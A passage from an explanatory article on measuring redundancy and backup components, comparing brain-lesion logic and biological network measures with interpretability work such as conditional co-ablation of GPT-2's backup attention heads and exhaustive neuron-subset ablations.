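| Entirely different features | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| The same three features | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 4.5 |
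| One feature in common with each other part | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

In the last row, redundancy is 4 × 3 − 6 = 6, and degeneracy is (3 − 1.5) + (5 − 3) + (6 − 4.5) = 5. The partly overlapping parts are less redundant than exact copies and slightly more degenerate. But the copies score 4.5 for degeneracy, so duplication alone can produce a high score.

The measures also work badly for a perfect backup. In the system where either A or B is enough, noise in A alone never changes the output, so A carries 0 bits, and so does B. If noise switches both on and off at random, the output disappears a quarter of the time, which gives 0.81 bits for the pair. Redundancy is then 0 + 0 − 0.81, or −0.81, even though each part can fully replace the other. Paclet and Duprat warn about this problem, which arises because the formula gives redundancy minus synergy, the information that appears only when several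 parts are taken together. With only two parts, degeneracy is always half of redundancy, so it adds no further information.

In *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022) applied the degeneracy measure to simulated gene networks with ten on-off nodes. At first, cutting connections raised the degeneracy score, probably because isolated nodes stopped changing and the measure can't distinguish a node that never changes from a robust one. When they made every node occasionally flip at random, cutting connections lowered the score, as expected. They also note that the measure detects a shared function only when noise disturbs one of the structures that share it.

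Even with a reliable redundancy score, an experimenter would not know which parts to remove. The formula gives a single number for the whole system and does not identify the redundant parts, as Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011) point out in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*.

### Lesions that spare a function

Neurologists face the problem of A and B whenever a patient has damage in one brain area and no obvious deficit. Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, argue that neither brain scans of healthy people nor studies of patients with brain damage can identify alternative systems on their own. If a healthy person uses two systems at once, a scan shows both as active but can't show that either would be enough. A patient who has lost only one of them may perform normally. Price and Friston propose alternating between the two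 methods, scanning both healthy people and patients to find which systems might support the function.

*Modules and brain mapping* (2011) gives the logic in terms of probabilities. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that a patient has damage in each of two areas, and assume that the two kinds of damage occur independently:

- If the task needs both areas, the chance of a deficit is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).
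- If either area is enough, the chance of a deficit is p₁ × p₂.

With an independent 10 percent chance of damage to each of two areas, 19 percent of patients would have a deficit when a task needs both areas, but only 1 percent would when either area is enough. A researcher studying a hundred patients might therefore see just one with damage to both areas.

*Modules and brain mapping* describes three patients who fit the second pattern. Two had damage in different parts of a set of left-hemisphere regions and could still read. The third had damage to the putamen, the insula and the parietal cortex, and could not read normally. The proposed explanation is that one reading pathway runs through the parietal cortex and another through the putamen and insula. Healthy readers with more activity in the putamen tended to have less in the parietal cortex, which supports this explanation. But there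 were only three patients, and the third had damage in more places, which could also explain the difference.

Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, call the effect of two lesions superadditive when it exceeds the combined effects of the same lesions made separately. They attribute this to degeneracy, which they illustrate with someone who can lift a cup with either hand. Their measure of degeneracy is not comparable to the one from the 1999 method, although both have the same name. They measure it as uncertainty about which of several causes produced an outcome, which is one bit if the left and right hands are equally likely to have lifted the cup.

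*Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions* (2004) points out that each person may have only one system for a function, and that this system may differ between people. A patient who can still do a task after damage to one system may never have used that system for the task, so spared performance doesn't show that another system took over.

### Finding a dormant backup

Gong and colleagues' proof that measurements of the intact model can miss a dormant backup rests on a small constructed example. A model's output is:

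output = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

Here w is a change in the logits that favors the answer, q is 1 while the primary parts are present and 0 after they are removed, and b is the activity of the backup. While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so removing the backup or changing it slightly has no effect. An irrelevant part with the same activity as the backup, but which doesn't appear in the equation, gives identical measurements. When q is 0, the bracket equals b, so the answer depends entirely on the backup.

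The proof shows only that this can happen in some model. It also covers only measurements of one part at a time. In the example, the backup is clearly wired differently from the irrelevant part.

To find real backups, Gong and colleagues use a procedure that they call conditional co-ablation. The researcher first has to supply a primary set, such as the three name movers. The procedure then has five steps:

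1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Remove one candidate head at a time and record how much the logits change.
3. Remove the primary set and record the new logits as a second baseline.
4. With the primary set still missing, remove each candidate again and record the change from the second baseline.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

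In the system where either A or B is enough, if A is the primary set, removing B changes the output by 0 when A is present and by 1 when A is absent, so B scores 1. The irrelevant part C scores 0. A counterweight scores negative because removing it changes the output only when the part it opposes is present.

The size of a change covers all tokens, so the researcher doesn't need to know the right answer. If vᵢ is the change in the logit of token i, and pᵢ is that token's probability in the intact model, then:

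size = average over prompts of Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

v̄ is the average change weighted by the same probabilities. A change that raises all logits equally therefore has a size of zero, and changes to very unlikely tokens hardly count.

Gong and colleagues also prove that the change in a candidate's effect contains every interaction between it and the primary set. If the primary set has two members, s and t, the change in the effect of a candidate u is:

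I(u, s) + I(u, t) + I(u, s, t)

Each term I is the part of a joint effect that smaller groups don't explain. The procedure measures the sum of these terms directly, without testing every combination, but it can't determine how much each term contributes. Terms of opposite sign may also cancel.

### How well the procedure works

Removing the three name movers reduces GPT-2 small's performance on the Mary and John task by only 0.28 logits, but removing them together with the eight known backups reduces it by 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects. This is the superadditive pattern one would expect from backups.

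Gong and colleagues then tested whether their ranking placed those eight heads above the other 133 candidates. They report the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which would be 0.5 for a random ranking.

| Basis of the ranking | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Removing each head alone | 0.603 |
| Best of the standard intact-model scores | 0.665 |
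| Size of each head's effect after the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Much of the improvement comes from comparing each head's effect before and after the knockout. Subtracting one from the other removes heads that already had a large effect from the top of the list. With only eight backups among 141 candidates, an area of 0.941 still leaves room for mistakes near the top. Average precision, which is sensitive to these mistakes, was 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the best standard intact-model score.

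Gong and colleagues tested whether removing any three influential heads would expose the same backups. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage they caused, the size of the change in the output, and their depth in the model. With these sets as the primary set, the area fell to 0.40, with a spread of 0.13, so the rankings did no better than guessing. The eight heads respond specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

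The comparison with intact-model scores is less one-sided than the table suggests. One method reached 0.93 without removing the name movers, by looking for heads that tend to be active together. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the method compares heads with one another instead of scoring each one separately. But the heads it chose were a poorer substitute for the known backups than co-ablation's. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers along with each method's top eight heads, the margin differed from the documented knockout's by 1.79 logits for this method and 0.99 for co-ablation. The difference for random heads was 1.24, so even co-ablation's heads were far from an exact match.

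The procedure can also help complete a circuit. Gong and colleagues kept only a chosen set of heads active and compared the effect of removing the name movers from this circuit with the effect of removing them from the full model. The effects differed by 0.47 logits for a circuit without the backups, by 0.24 with the top eight heads from co-ablation added, and by 0.50 with random heads added instead. In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, completing a set of induction heads this way always worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

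### Every subset of twelve neurons

If a group of components is small, a researcher can test the removal of every combination instead of choosing one. Yavuz (2026) did this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* for groups of 12 neurons, each of which has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets. A demonstration by the company Goodfire prompted the study. Removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". This showed that the group mattered, but not whether all 18 neurons were necessary or whether others would have worked as well.

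Yavuz used similar two-step questions with three smaller models. One question, for example, requires the model to get from The Lion King to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz gave 12 selected neurons the values they had when the model answered only the first step, and counted a flip when the model came to prefer that step's answer, in this case "Simba". Changing all 12 neurons together flipped the answer to most questions, while changing 12 random neurons never did.

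| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Of these, questions where non-overlapping subsets each flip the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

The smallest subset that flipped an answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and the model. A researcher who reported only one such subset as the cause of the answer would often have missed another that shared no neurons with it.

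These alternatives, however, are different ways to change the model's answer, whereas a backup is another way to preserve it. The neurons' effects were close to additive, with a simple sum explaining 84 to 90 percent of the variation between subsets. If the right answer leads by 3 logits and each of four neurons can lower the lead by 1.6, any two of them can flip the answer, so two separate pairs can each do it without any interaction. Yavuz also replaced the neurons' values with ones that favored the competing answer, which is a different test from removing them.

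The additive picture also explains why alternatives were more common when the model was less confident, because fewer neurons are needed to overturn a small lead. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a lead below 4 logits, but only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the exact split is only suggestive.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that testing every subset doesn't solve the problem of choosing what to replace a part with. In a fourth model, zeroing 12 neurons reduced the right answer's lead by 27 percent on questions about capital cities, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons hardly varied between questions, so the answer depended on a nearly constant signal that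 carried no detectable information about any particular city. Zeroing each of the 4,096 subsets gave closely consistent results, but these were still misleading about what the neurons do.

### When joint damage is smaller than the sum

Some models that researchers describe as redundant do not behave like systems with backups. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. He used an auxiliary network to split the model's residual stream into features, many of which correspond to known biological processes. He then removed related features one at a time, in pairs and in threes, and measured the effects on features in a later layer.

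Removing two features together had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and removing three features from the same process had 0.59 times the sum. If removing each feature alone had an effect of 1, removing two would have an effect of 1.48 and removing three would have an effect of 1.77, so each additional removal adds less. Among 5,000 affected later features, the joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94.1 percent of cases and larger in 0.14 percent.

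Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, and it suggests that the features' effects overlap. With backups in GPT-2, however, the joint effect is larger than the sum of the individual effects. If either of two features could fully replace the other, removing only one would have no effect and the ratio would be far above 1. The near absence of superadditive effects is therefore evidence against such backups among the features tested.

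The data don't support Kendiukhov's further conclusion that the model doesn't use logic that requires several features at once. As the first table in this section shows, when an output needs both parts, each single knockout reduces it as much as the joint knockout does, which gives a ratio of 0.5. Ratios below 1 are therefore consistent with such logic, though overlapping effects could also produce them.

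### The case for single knockouts

A defender of single knockouts can reply that backups matter less in practice than in constructed examples. Self-repair is usually partial, so removing an important part still does some damage. If a few parts matter much more than the rest, they should stand out despite partial repair.

The argument works as long as the differences in importance are larger than the distortion from repair. If a network restores a fraction r of a part's direct effect, the part appears to have only 1 − r of its real importance. With the 70 percent restored in the middle layers of the Chinchilla model, a part with a direct effect of 2 logits would appear to contribute 0.6 and still rank above an unrepaired part that contributes 0.5. A repaired part has to be more than 1/(1 − r) times as important as an unrepaired one to rank above it. This ratio is about 3.3 at 70 percent repair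 and 10 at 90 percent, and at 100 percent no ratio is large enough.

Some evidence suggests that importance is very uneven. In Geneformer, 72 of 4,065 features (1.8 percent) each significantly affected more than 1,000 later features, compared with an average of 343. This evidence is indirect because it measures how many features respond to a removal, not how much worse the model performs. Removing the five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B provides more direct evidence, since it clearly reduced the model's score. If the weaker repair that Gupta and colleagues found in larger Pythia models is general, the defense will also apply better to large models than to small ones.

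But the defense fails in the best-studied case. The name movers are the main source of the answer in GPT-2, yet removing all three reduces the margin by only about a tenth. In the three smaller Pythia models, removing name-retrieving heads slightly improved the answer, so a ranking by damage would have put these heads below heads that do nothing. Lasting knockouts in animals can mislead in the same way. For example, zebrafish with a mutation in *egfl7* are nearly normal. Repair also varies from part to part, so even partial repair can change the order of a ranking. This may be one reason direct and total effects matched so poorly in the Chinchilla model.

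The defense is also only about primary parts. Ranking heads by single knockouts found GPT-2's backups only slightly better than chance.

Single knockouts are much better at showing that a part matters than at showing that it doesn't. A large drop in performance is good evidence that the part has some role, if the drop doesn't depend on what replaces the part. A small drop could mean irrelevance, repair or a dormant backup. In language models, researchers can often narrow this down by also measuring the part's direct effect on the answer, which is how Wang and colleagues found the name movers. A part with a large direct effect and a small total effect is an obvious candidate for a joint knockout, although this check misses parts that affect the answer only through later components.

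### The cost of joint knockouts

The number of possible combinations grows very quickly. The 144 heads in GPT-2 small form 487,344 sets of three and about nine quadrillion sets of 11, which is the number of name movers and their backups. Doubling Yavuz's group from 12 neurons to 24 would raise the number of subsets from 4,096 to almost 17 million. Kendiukhov tested eight of the roughly 11 billion possible sets of three features at the layer he studied.

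The 1999 measures also require too much computation for large networks. Albert and colleagues calculate that a network of 100 nodes can be divided in two in more than 10³⁰ ways, and the full degeneracy measure averages over all of them. They propose a measure that needs less computation and uses only the network's wiring diagram. It is the share of connections that one can delete while every node can still activate or inhibit the same nodes as before. They can estimate it for networks of thousands of nodes, but two paths that look equivalent in a diagram may differ greatly in strength, so the measure can't replace a knockout.

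Conditional co-ablation avoids most of the computation because the researcher has already chosen what to remove first. It takes two runs for each candidate and two more for the baselines, or 284 for the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues' scan took about six seconds on that model and six minutes on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. The procedure depends on starting with the right primary set, so the researcher can't begin if single knockouts have already led them to dismiss those parts.

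Each new combination tested in animals may require more surgery or another group of animals, and neurologists have to wait for patients who happen to have the right damage. Experimenters therefore usually test combinations that anatomy suggests, such as the two hemispheres of the mouse premotor cortex. This is sensible when the likely backup is known, but it can't reveal one that nobody suspected.

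Removing more parts also makes the result harder to interpret. A large joint knockout may put a model into a state that no text would produce, or disrupt other areas of a brain, so that performance collapses for reasons unrelated to missing backups. The matched sets in Gong and colleagues' experiment are a good control for this because they show the effect of equally damaging removals of the wrong heads.

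### Which part is responsible

A common test of whether something caused an outcome is whether the outcome would have happened without it. When either A or B alone is enough to produce the output, neither passes this test, even though the output has a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination when both produce the output, and preemption when one produces it and the other would have done so in its absence.

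Single knockouts give the same result in cases of overdetermination and preemption. The two hemispheres of the mouse cortex are close to an overdetermined case because both hold the plan. GPT-2's name movers and their backups are closer to preemption. The name movers still seem responsible for "Mary", even though other heads would have supplied the name in their absence.

In a mathematical framework for the robustness of biological networks, Ay and Krakauer distinguish a node's causal contribution to the network's function from what they call exclusion dependence, which is how much that function changes after the node is removed. In these terms, the name movers have a large contribution and a small exclusion dependence. A knockout measures only exclusion dependence, so a small knockout effect is consistent with a large contribution.

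Some methods instead divide the credit among the parts. Neuron Shapley, a 2020 method by Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou, averages the effect of adding a part over many combinations of other parts. If either A or B alone is enough, adding A to an empty system raises the output by 1, while adding it to a system that already contains B changes nothing. A and B therefore each get a score of 0.5. This correctly shows that both parts matter, which single knockouts do not. But B gets half the credit even if it was dormant in the intact system and A produced all the output.

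A knockout can also change which components produce the answer. The backups are a main source of "Mary" once the name movers are gone, but that doesn't show that they are a main source in the intact model. The name movers explain why GPT-2 normally answers "Mary", but preventing that answer requires removing the backups as well.
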